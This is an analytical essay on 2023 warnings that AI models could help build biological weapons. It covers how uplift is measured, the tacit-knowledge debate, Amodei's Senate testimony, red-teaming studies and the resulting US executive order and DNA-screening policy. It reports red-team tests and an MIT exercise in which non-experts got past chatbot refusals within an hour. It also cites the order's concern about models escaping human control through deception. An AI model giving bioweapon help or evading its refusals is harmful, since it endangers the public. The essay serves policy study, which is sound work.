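# Warnings that AI could help build biological weapons, and how they shaped the national-security view of frontier models

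## What it means for an AI model to help someone build a biological weapon

A biological weapon is a germ, or a poison made by a living thing, that someone uses to hurt people, animals or crops. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. In 2023, some of the companies building these models, along with biosecurity specialists, told the US government that the models might soon help people with no scientific training make such weapons. Their warnings did much to persuade US policymakers to treat frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as a weapons problem. Whether the warnings were right depends partly on what "help" means, and people who disagree about the danger have often meant different things by it.

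Officials usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the label CBRN, though these weapons are very different. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 565 such events between 1990 and 2020, of which 434 involved chemicals and 123 involved biological agents. Most of the CBRN record therefore concerns poisons and gases, which do not spread from one victim to the next as some germs do.

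"Dual-use" has two meanings. Biologists use it for knowledge or tools that can do good or harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the example of models that learn from protein data, which researchers used during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but which could also be misused. In export law, the term describes goods with both civilian and military uses, whoever holds them. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 then used it to name a new legal category, the "dual-use foundation model".

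### From intent to attack

A person who wants to carry out a biological attack has to choose an aim, obtain material, produce the agent and deliver it, while avoiding detection throughout. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, Batalis (2024) makes the main distinction between planning, which happens on paper or on a screen, and physical execution. She adds that real projects return to earlier steps and repeat them.

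Lack of information is the main obstacle at the planning stage, but Batalis points out that much of what a chatbot can offer there is already in scientific papers, teaching materials and videos. The concern is that a model still does more than a search engine. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that it can combine many sources, explain the result at a beginner's level and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about.

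The next obstacle is getting the material, which a model can give advice about but cannot supply. US law controls who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, export rules restrict their movement, and several companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying.

A bioengineering researcher argued in War on the Rocks in 2026 that every route to releasing an AI-designed virus still requires a trained technician. The same article puts the number of workers with those skills in the tens of thousands, which makes the requirement less reassuring. A finished agent is also not yet a weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley stresses in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that it must survive several further stages, each requiring its own expertise, and that some agents in both the American and Soviet programmes failed partway through.

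Delivery involves planning and organisation, and researchers have studied it less. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, says the operational side of weapons development is less well understood. Most tests of models cover laboratory work, so they will miss it if models turn out to be most useful for logistics.

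The need to avoid detection makes all of this harder. A secret group cannot recruit openly or ask outside experts why something went wrong. Ouagrham-Gormley finds in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that secrecy also restricts the spread of knowledge inside covert programmes, which are usually short of it already. A model could ease this problem a little, because a small group can consult it without bringing in another person. But consulting it leaves a record with the company that runs it, unless the group uses an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run privately.

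### What written instructions leave out

Virologists, like cooks, have tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Much of the dispute about AI and biological weapons is about how much of this knowledge a model can replace.

Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a production site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Even with state backing, the staff there could not make the weapon from the documents, and they took five years to succeed. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the local plant and conditions took three more years of experiments. The final weapon differed from the original.

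Judging by Stepnogorsk, a chatbot that is just a very good set of protocols will not get a beginner far. Sandbrink thinks a chatbot could be more than that, at least for some kinds of tacit knowledge. He expects little effect on "somatic" knowledge, the muscle memory of handling equipment. But a model that covers many fields and can answer follow-up questions might make it easier to acquire "weak" tacit knowledge, the adjustments that people could put into words but never wrote down, and "communal" knowledge, which arises where several fields meet. Revill and Jefferson (2023) similarly argue that information technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

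Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this treats tacit knowledge as a stock of laboratory tips. Some of what skilled people do is unconscious, so they could not describe it. Some of it belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in the habits of an organisation. She also raises a problem specific to AI, which is that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. The Hindustan Times feature *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) presents this as the paradox of uplift.

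Both writers agree that a model does not give anyone hands-on training, but they disagree about the rest. The Stepnogorsk case does not quite settle their disagreement, because a model, unlike a written protocol, can answer questions, though sometimes wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, takes a middle position, accepting that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge but reporting substantial uncertainty about how much this changes the risk in practice.

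Both camps cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. Sarin is a chemical weapon, and the cult's attempts at biological weapons failed. In Sandbrink's account, its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, may have misunderstood a basic fact about one of his agents, and in another project he got stuck in the laboratory despite having the relevant protocols. ChatGPT could explain the basic fact when Sandbrink tried it in June 2023, and he thinks an AI laboratory assistant might have helped with the second problem. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the cult's failure to poor organisation and management, which also held back state programmes.

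Sandbrink allows that Aum also failed for other reasons, which seems right. A chatbot might have corrected the scientist, but it is much harder to see how it would have fixed the problems within the cult. The subway attack also shows that a group that has produced an agent must still release it effectively. According to Transformer, the cult had planned a far more lethal method of release but did not manage it.

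### Who has something to gain

Novices, people with little or no laboratory training in biology, have the most to learn from a model. They are also the least able to notice its mistakes, and learning more does not help them if they cannot obtain the material or do the laboratory work.

Trained biologists start well ahead of novices. But in Ouagrham-Gormley's view, as reported in George Mason University's (2024) introduction to a podcast with her, even a comprehensive understanding of civilian biology does not easily turn into weapons expertise. A model might fill in a neighbouring specialism that a biologist never studied, and the biologist can judge its answers. Trained people could therefore gain more than novices, as Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggests to Hindustan Times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as an open question. The answer matters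 a great deal for policy, because there are far more novices than biologists.

State programmes have staff, money and laboratories, so they have little need for a chatbot to explain the basics. They have struggled more with getting the stages to work together and finding a use for the finished weapons. Sandbrink notes that the United States left its biological weapons of the 1960s out of its war plans because they did not store well and might have harmed friendly troops. For states, he worries more about biological design tools, his term for models that learn from biological data and help design proteins and other biological agents. These tools could make a weapon more predictable and so more attractive to a government. He argues that language models mostly widen access to existing abilities, while design tools raise the limit of what anyone can do. The two are converging, since general-purpose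 AI systems can now operate some specialised tools for their users.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than comparable people do without it. Studies usually compare people using a model with an internet-only group, whose members may search the web but may not use a model. Without that group, a study shows only that a model can produce alarming text. If a beginner could have found the same facts with a search engine in the same time, the model has provided no uplift on that task.

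In an invented example, an attack requires success at five stages, and a person with only the internet has a 40% chance at each. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If a model doubles the person's chance at one stage to 80% and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to about 2%.

Out of a hundred such people, two succeed where one did before, and 98 still fail. The uplift is twofold in relative terms and one percentage point in absolute terms. The same result can be accurately reported as "AI doubles the risk" or "AI adds one percentage point", and a reader who sees only one of these will probably get the wrong idea.

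The example also shows why the stages that a model does not help with still matter. If one of them is much harder, with a 4% chance of success, the overall chance is about 0.1% without the model and 0.2% with it. Relative uplift is still twofold, but absolute uplift shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point. This arithmetic supports Ouagrham-Gormley's criticism that threat assessments isolate a single stage. Real stages are not independent, however, and a group that learns from one failure may do better at the next attempt.

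Small absolute changes are hard to detect as well. A trial would need roughly 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance threshold. A much smaller trial will most likely find no statistically significant difference, even if the model doubles the success rate. Researchers therefore tend to measure easier, harmless tasks, on which more people succeed, and must then argue about what the results imply for the real task.

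### How often anyone tries

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, so uplift produces no attacks if nobody attempts one. If there are 50 attempts and each has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is about 39%. At 2%, the expected number is 1, and the chance of at least one is about 64%.

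A model might also change the number of attempts. Sandbrink warns that if AI makes a laboratory feat look more achievable, more groups and individuals may try. If the number of attempts in the example had tripled to 150, the expected number of successes at 2% would be three, and most of the increase would have come from the extra attempts. People act on what they believe about their chances, so even an exaggerated belief in AI's help could have this effect. Batalis describes the reverse effect, in which malicious actors may be less likely to pursue biological weapons if they expect to fail or be caught.

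Very few terrorist attacks so far have used biological weapons. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a January 2024 report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for the research organisation RAND, describes an attack-planning experiment and cites figures from the Global Terrorism Database. Of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded there over about fifty years, 36 used a biological weapon. The report gives this share as 0.0001 percent, but the correct figure is about 0.017 percent, or one attack in roughly 5,800. The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, and the median death toll was zero.

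Other counts differ because they use different definitions. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) cite 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and, separately, 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015. They caution that many such events were hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties. Of the 42 incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, causing five deaths in the United States.

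Biological attacks remain extremely rare, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer notes. Few people have both the skill to carry out an attack and the desire to do so. The fear is that AI could give the skill to people who already have the desire.

The base rate is good evidence that terrorists seldom choose biological weapons and that most recorded biological attacks have killed no one. It is weaker evidence about the chance of success, because a list of attacks leaves out projects that failed before an attack took place. It is even weaker evidence about a large deliberate epidemic, because no attack in these counts came close to that scale.

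## The warnings of 2023 and the tests behind them

In 2023, past attacks gave US officials little reason to expect AI-assisted bioterrorism. The people who warned them that year relied on expert judgement and on small tests in which someone asked a chatbot for help and assessed the answers. Some testers published almost nothing about their tests. None published a comparison with a group that used only the internet, so outsiders could not tell how much the models added.

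### RAND's president and OpenAI's testers

As president of RAND, Jason Matheny was one of the first to warn Congress that AI could help build biological weapons. He had earlier directed the US intelligence agencies' advanced research body and worked at the White House. On 28 February 2023 he told the House intelligence committee that synthetic biology and AI were two significant threats to national security (*RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2023). On 8 March he told a Senate committee that the country was unprepared for several uses of AI, including "the design of advanced biological weapons" (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). The last of his eight recommendations was to spend more on biodefence, because people might use AI to design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones.

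In his March testimony, Matheny worried about what Sandbrink calls raising the limit of what anyone can do, which is a different danger from a chatbot that coaches a beginner. He mentioned neither novices nor language models, and he reported no test. He came closer to discussing chatbots in April, when he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that applying "some of these large models" to biological weapons posed grave risks, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). RAND's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records him saying at the same hearing that new bioweapons without reliable defences kept him up at night.

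In his March testimony, Matheny pointed out that most of the people able to assess AI systems worked in the private sector, and that the government had rarely used them for national security. A senator who wanted to check a company's warning about its own models would therefore have had to ask that company or another one.

OpenAI published an early test of this kind in March 2023 in the system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards. The company had asked outside specialists to probe early versions of the model, and some examined whether it could help a person seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They judged that GPT-4 alone was not enough to obtain such weapons. They also thought it could find obscure public information faster than ordinary search tools and explain it to a non-expert, although some of its answers were vague or wrong.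 OpenAI reported no comparison group, so the claim that GPT-4 did better than a search engine rested on the specialists' impressions.

### An hour in an MIT classroom

The first test with beginners came in June 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Participants without a scientific background spent one hour, in three groups of three or four, finding out whether chatbots would help them plan a deliberate pandemic. Anyone with graduate training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, which was limited to 25 questions per group. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, and they did no laboratory work.

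At the end of the hour, the groups reported what they had learned, and Soice and colleagues based their paper on those reports. They acknowledge that this was informal, calling it a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records. The students had also heard experts talk about biological risk earlier in the course, so they probably knew better than most beginners what to ask.

From this, Soice and colleagues conclude that language models will make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. They concede that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process, but attribute this mostly to gaps in public knowledge about which agents could cause a pandemic, and only partly to the chatbots. The participants only produced answers on a screen, and the paper reports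 no evidence about whether any of them could have acted on those answers.

Even without a comparison group, the exercise was good evidence that the safeguards of mid-2023 were weak. Companies had trained some of these chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and beginners got past the refusals within an hour. The exercise was much poorer evidence of uplift. Soice and colleagues credit the chatbots with directing students to the published sources that an expert would have chosen, but a search engine can also lead people to published sources.

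Even with an internet-only comparison group, a study of this size would have been too small to produce a statistically significant result. Suppose three more groups had tried the task with only a search engine and all had failed, while all three chatbot groups succeeded. If three of the six groups were going to succeed whatever tools they had, there would be a 10% chance that all three had been given the same tools, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

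The paper also makes proposals, which are more specific than its evidence. Soice and colleagues wanted outside experts to evaluate new models before release and all DNA orders to be screened. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, which they estimated would exclude less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

### What Amodei told the Senate

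Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known warning of 2023 on 25 July, in testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term ones and asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, which he defined as two to three years. His main worry for that period was the misuse of biology.

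The central passage is short, and it combines an observation about the models of 2023 with an extrapolation to later ones and a condition.

Amodei writes that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that isn't available on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI could supply this knowledge, and found that models at the time could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

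Amodei described the study only "at a very coarse level of detail", so readers of his testimony could not check the results themselves. He offered senators a private briefing and said that the officials and researchers Anthropic had already briefed all found the results disquieting.

The next day, Anthropic published a little more in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). It reported that it had spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts who red-teamed its model, meaning that they acted as adversaries and tried to misuse it. The experts used a version without the public product's monitoring tools. The model gave expert-level answers infrequently in most of the areas they studied, but often in some.

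Anthropic also thought that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone, and do things they otherwise couldn't. In the post, it called both effects "likely small today", though growing fairly fast. Amodei left this estimate out of his testimony. The post also lists a comparison between language models and a search engine as a very important future experiment. The six-month study therefore showed what the model could produce when experts questioned it, but did not measure what beginners could do with the answers.

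The argument depends more on the extrapolation, which Amodei calls "straightforward". Elsewhere in the testimony, he explains the trend behind it. He suggests measuring an AI system's power, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of the chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Power measured this way would grow about 5.7-fold a year at the lowest rates and 20-fold at the highest, or between 32-fold and 8,000-fold over two to three years.

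That range is very wide, and even a narrower one would not have been enough, because Amodei does not show how many more difficult steps a model could handle for a given increase in training power. The published support is a remark by Anthropic that it had found signs of models becoming more capable as they got larger. Predicting that models will go from handling some of the steps to handling all of them requires assuming that the remaining steps are the same kind of problem, which is doubtful if those steps depend on tacit knowledge.

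He also moves quickly from knowledge to attacks. He writes that models that supplied all the missing pieces could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack. But the missing pieces he describes are knowledge, and an attacker would still need the material, the practical skill and a way to deliver the weapon.

Amodei was warning about models whose developers fail to put "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" in place. Anthropic had already added some safeguards to Claude, training it to refuse dangerous requests and building systems to detect users who broke the company's rules. Amodei feared that other developers would be less careful, and that bad actors might steal a model, build their own or adapt an open-weight one.

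### What he said aloud

Amodei's spoken statement to the senators was shorter and blunter than his written one. He made the same observation with the same hedge, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, but he left the condition about guardrails out of his forecast. He had written of a wider range of people having the technical capability for an attack, but he spoke of "many more actors" being able to carry attacks out.

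His language grew stronger during the questions. The written forecast was of a "substantial risk", but in one answer he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", without the condition attached to the written forecast. He restored that condition near the end, when he urged Congress to aim for 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and warned of a really bad time if nothing was restraining AI systems by then. The careful version was in the record, but senators who only listened heard a firmer prediction than the one he had submitted.

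Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, suggested a shorter timeline than any of the witnesses, with superhuman AI perhaps a couple of years away, and imagined a system that could develop a pandemic virus on its own. Amodei replied that truly autonomous models were probably further off than the biological risks, though perhaps not by much. The other two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also mentioned biological weapons, but neither presented a test.

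### What would count as the forecast coming true

Two to three years after the hearing is July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei did not say how to check the forecast, so any test has to be based on his wording.

The most direct test would repeat the original study. Experts would ask a leading model released by July 2026 about the difficult steps that Anthropic had in mind in 2023, and judge whether it fills in all of them correctly and reliably. They would have to switch off the model's safeguards, or use an open-weight model with them removed, because Amodei was forecasting what would happen without guardrails. If the model still missed some steps or got them wrong, the capability would not have arrived on time. Outsiders can only approximate this test because Anthropic has not published its list of steps.

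Amodei also expected that such models could greatly widen the range of capable people. Expert grading cannot settle that. Confirming it would require a trial in which people without specialised training did much better with a model than a group with only internet access. The tasks would have to include laboratory work, because a plausible written plan doesn't show that someone can carry it out.

His forecast could be right even if no attack occurs. A model might have the capability while safeguards keep it from malicious users, or while nobody able to use it wants to.

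The forecast is also hard to test because "substantial risk" doesn't specify a probability. If Amodei meant 30%, a correct estimate would still leave a 70% chance that the capability didn't appear. Its absence would be evidence against the written forecast but wouldn't refute it. It would be stronger evidence against the claim he made when answering questions, where he used the word "likely".

### How the press reported it

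Reporters covering the hearing mostly worked from Amodei's spoken statement, so some of the omissions in their stories were his. Bartz's Reuters story, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, omitted more. It quotes Amodei saying that AI tools can "fill in some of these steps" but leaves out the next words in the official record, "incompletely and unreliably."

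Another quotation in the story differs from the official record in a way that changes its meaning. In the record, the phrase about many more actors carrying out attacks is part of the extrapolation and follows the words "substantial risk" and the two-to-three-year time frame. Bartz's version omits the time frame and the word "risk" and starts a new sentence with the phrase, about a grave threat to national security, so a reader could easily take it as a description of existing models. Bartz does report Amodei as saying that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon and that he considered the risk medium-term, which partly corrects that impression.

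The story also opens with AI helping "otherwise unskilled" people. Amodei did not use that phrase in his written testimony or opening statement. He spoke of a wider range of actors, which could mean complete beginners but could equally mean biologists from neighbouring fields. The idea of the unskilled bioterrorist comes more from the MIT exercise and paraphrases like this one than from Amodei.

Not every outlet dropped the caveats. Fox News and The Washington Times (2023) both kept the words "incompletely and unreliably", and The Washington Times also reported the risk as "substantial". Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) described AI as "much closer than anticipated" to helping produce weapons of mass destruction. But other papers reprint Reuters stories, and the agency's shortened quotation appeared as far away as Malaysia.

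### Test tubes at the White House

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, met with White House officials in 2023 to warn them that AI could help people build biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a small black box holding a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

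A February 2026 RAND commentary retells the story and adds that the chatbot offered ideas about carrying out an attack. The commentary treats the briefing as a sign of how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to making biological weapons.

The demonstration does not support so strong a conclusion. Casagrande was an expert who could tell good advice from bad, which a novice cannot do. He brought ingredients, but the difficulties at Stepnogorsk began only after the staff had their materials and instructions. The tubes may have shown more about how easily people can obtain the materials than about the chatbot. The demonstration also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether he would have filled the same tubes using a search engine. It was still a very effective way to explain the worry to officials who would never read a technical paper.

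In October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that none of 17 participants using an open-weight model obtained enough information to acquire a pandemic virus, though one came close. This study had no internet-only group either.

The six warnings in eight months reflected less agreement than their number suggests. Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt helped write both MIT papers. Amodei cited Matheny's March testimony as raising similar concerns, but Matheny had discussed the design of new pathogens and had not reported any test.

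### The missing comparison group

Critics of the warnings mainly objected that nobody had measured how well people did without a model. The 2023 tests could at best estimate how well comparable people did with one.

In June 2023, Sandbrink called it an open question whether current models were better than search engines at teaching dual-use subjects. Later that year, in *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn reviewed the research that policy papers were citing against open-weight models. 1a3orn argued that this research did not show that the models gave a would-be bioterrorist more help than the internet already did, largely because the experiments had no control group.

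Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the objection into a general method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that researchers should assess marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Researchers must first establish what attackers could do without the model and what defences already exist. The paper concluded that existing research was not yet sufficient to assess marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons.

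This seems right as a judgement on the evidence published in 2023. But a study without a comparison group also cannot show that the models added nothing. Anthropic's experts did make a rough comparison when they judged that certain knowledge was missing from Google and textbooks. An expert with decades of experience may be a fair judge of that, but outsiders cannot check the judgement when the company withholds the questions and answers.

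The people giving the warnings had a reason to withhold details, since a full account of what a model got right about biological weapons could help an attacker. Anthropic called the details of its findings highly sensitive. Soice and colleagues said they published because they wanted somebody to fix the weakness and thought the biological agents in the exercise were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if released.

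This is a good reason to keep the model's answers private, but a weaker one for leaving out how many people took part, whom the testers compared them with and how they scored. Anthropic later showed that a company can publish some of these details safely. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, reported that novices with the company's latest model had done somewhat better than participants without one, and that even the best plan from someone using the model contained critical mistakes. Neither statement would help an attacker, and the public can learn more about uplift from the two of them than from all of the 2023 testimony.

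The other defence of the warnings is that Congress often takes years to pass a law. If it had waited for proof that models could help with every step, those models would already have been in use. Amodei told the senators to make policy for where the technology would be in two to three years. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, made a similar argument before another Senate subcommittee in November 2023. He wanted Congress to require red-teaming from developers whose models posed significant dual-use risks, and to have a government agency audit the models.

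This argument is stronger if an attack could kill millions of people, because even a small chance of one would then justify some expense. Anthropic has since cited the potential consequences to defend its early focus on biological weapons, while granting that scepticism is understandable.

The warnings justified some measures better than others. Amodei asked for testing of models and funding for research on how to test them. Both would have been worthwhile even if the forecast was wrong, because the tests would have shown whether it was. He also told the senators that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. A slowdown is a much bigger step, and the public case for it in 2023 rested on a study that outsiders could not examine and a trend in computing power. The argument for acting early cannot make up for weak evidence, because acting before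 a capability arrives is sensible only if there is good reason to expect it.

Amodei did not get a mandatory testing law within the period he had named. In June 2026, about six weeks before that period ended, he published an essay arguing that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), his proposals still went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

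## How the warnings entered US law and policy

The White House was already working on AI and biological weapons when Amodei testified. On 21 July 2023, four days before the hearing, it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release, and to pay attention to ways a model could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons. Eight more companies joined in September.

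In *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, Inglesby (2023) praised the companies for agreeing to independent testing for biological risks, but their commitments carried no penalty for testing badly.

In the week before the hearing, Senators Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have required the health department to assess whether AI could help people develop dangerous pathogens or biological weapons. Markey also introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have required companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen every order. Congress passed neither bill that year, and the main federal response came from the president.

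### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), defines a dual-use foundation model as one that learns from broad data, works in many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

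The first example of such a task is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The other examples are powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception.

Amodei had left open whether he meant beginners or trained biologists. The order's example refers to "non-experts", so a model that only helped a virologist do something new would not fit it, although it might still qualify under the general wording about serious risks.

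Applying this example also means estimating uplift, and the order set no standard for how much counted as "substantially".

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards that made the public version refuse dangerous requests. This makes sense in a rule about capability, because somebody who steals a model may be able to remove its refusals.

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Companies building these models, or planning to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the trained parameters, how they protected those parameters from theft, and the results of red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to include any results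 on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons.

The reporting rules only required companies to disclose the results of tests they had run, so a company that never tested its model for biological risk had nothing to report. The rules also gave officials no power to stop a release. They were still an improvement on July 2023, when Anthropic could choose which officials to brief and what to tell them.

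### Counting operations

The definition would have been hard to apply directly because there was no agreed test for it. Biden left the technical conditions to the Commerce Department and set an interim threshold based on computing power. Developers had to report any model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

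Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would perform 10²³ operations in about 17 minutes and 10²⁶ in about 12 days.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the main threshold. It estimates about 5 × 10²⁶, five times the threshold, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. These are outside estimates, but each would have to be off by a factor of five to put its model on the other side of the threshold.

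OpenAI would therefore not have had to report GPT-4, even though the company's own testers thought it could find obscure information about weapons faster than a search engine. xAI would have had to report Grok 4 regardless of what data it had used to train the model. It never had to do so under this rule, because Grok 4 came out after the order had lapsed.

Under the biological threshold, a developer would have had to report a protein model trained with 10²⁴ operations, but not GPT-4, which took 20 times as many. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that the lower threshold meant more oversight for biological models than for general-purpose ones. The drafters evidently worried about Sandbrink's biological design tools as well as chatbots. Many design tools are too small or too specialised to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, yet the interim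 rule covered "any model" above the threshold. The order did not explain how the definition and the interim rule fitted together.

Counting operations is practical because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use, but finds out what the model can do only afterwards. Larger models had also tended to be more capable. The threshold was a reasonable way to decide which companies should file reports, as long as nobody treated it as a measure of biological skill.

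The order's computing threshold would have gone out of date quickly. Amodei told the Senate that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.25 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold. The order required the Commerce Department to update the reporting conditions regularly. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it.

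### Reports on weapons and open models

Biden also asked for studies of whether the danger was real. He gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The department had to identify which types of model might present such risks, recommend ways to regulate those models, and consider how AI could help counter the same threats.

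The department completed its report in April 2024 and warned that AI could lower barriers for attackers at every level of skill. The order had required it to consult AI companies, academics, outside testers and the Department of Energy. Consulting the companies was hard to avoid, since they had the models and much of the test data, but it meant that the government's assessment was not fully independent of the people who had given the warnings.

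The order also told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open-weight models, which the two MIT papers had treated as especially dangerous. The department's NTIA reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence about their marginal risks to justify restrictions, but it kept open the option of restricting some future models. So within nine months of the order, a federal agency had accepted the critics' main point about the missing comparison, at least for open-weight models.

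### Screening DNA orders

The part of the order on synthetic DNA affected biologists most directly. Researchers buy custom strands from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen these requests compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

The idea of mandatory screening is much older than the warnings about chatbots. According to CSET, biosecurity experts had recommended it for nearly two decades. The health department published voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. Most suppliers had also joined an industry group whose members promise to screen.

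Biden ordered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. He also told agencies that fund life-science research to require, as a condition of funding, that grant holders buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The reason given in the order was that AI's capabilities could "substantially" increase the risk of people misusing synthetic DNA.

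OSTP published the framework on 29 April 2024. It also covered benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The online summary *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* says suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders and kept records.

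Screening has an advantage over the other measures in the order because its value depends little on who was right about uplift. An attacker who needs synthetic DNA has to get it from somewhere, whether the plan came from a model, a textbook or training in virology.

The order required screening only as a condition of federal research grants. CSET pointed out that this would cover most biological research but not a lone attacker with no federal funding. Inglesby therefore asked Congress, nine days after Biden signed the order, to require screening for every buyer.

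### How much the warnings caused

The order's weapons provisions give AI as the reason for acting but do not mention a witness, company or experiment. Amodei's testimony came after the voluntary commitments and the Senate bills, so it cannot have prompted them. Inglesby's footnotes cite an October 2022 appeal by Representative Anna Eshoo, who urged the White House to deal with biosecurity risks from AI a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

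Officials also heard warnings in private. Anthropic had briefed them before Amodei testified, and it was one of the companies that signed the commitments. Rocco Casagrande brought his test tubes to the White House, according to Bloomberg Law. Officials could easily have picked up the concern this way, but these meetings are evidence only that they heard the warnings, not that they wrote any particular clause in response.

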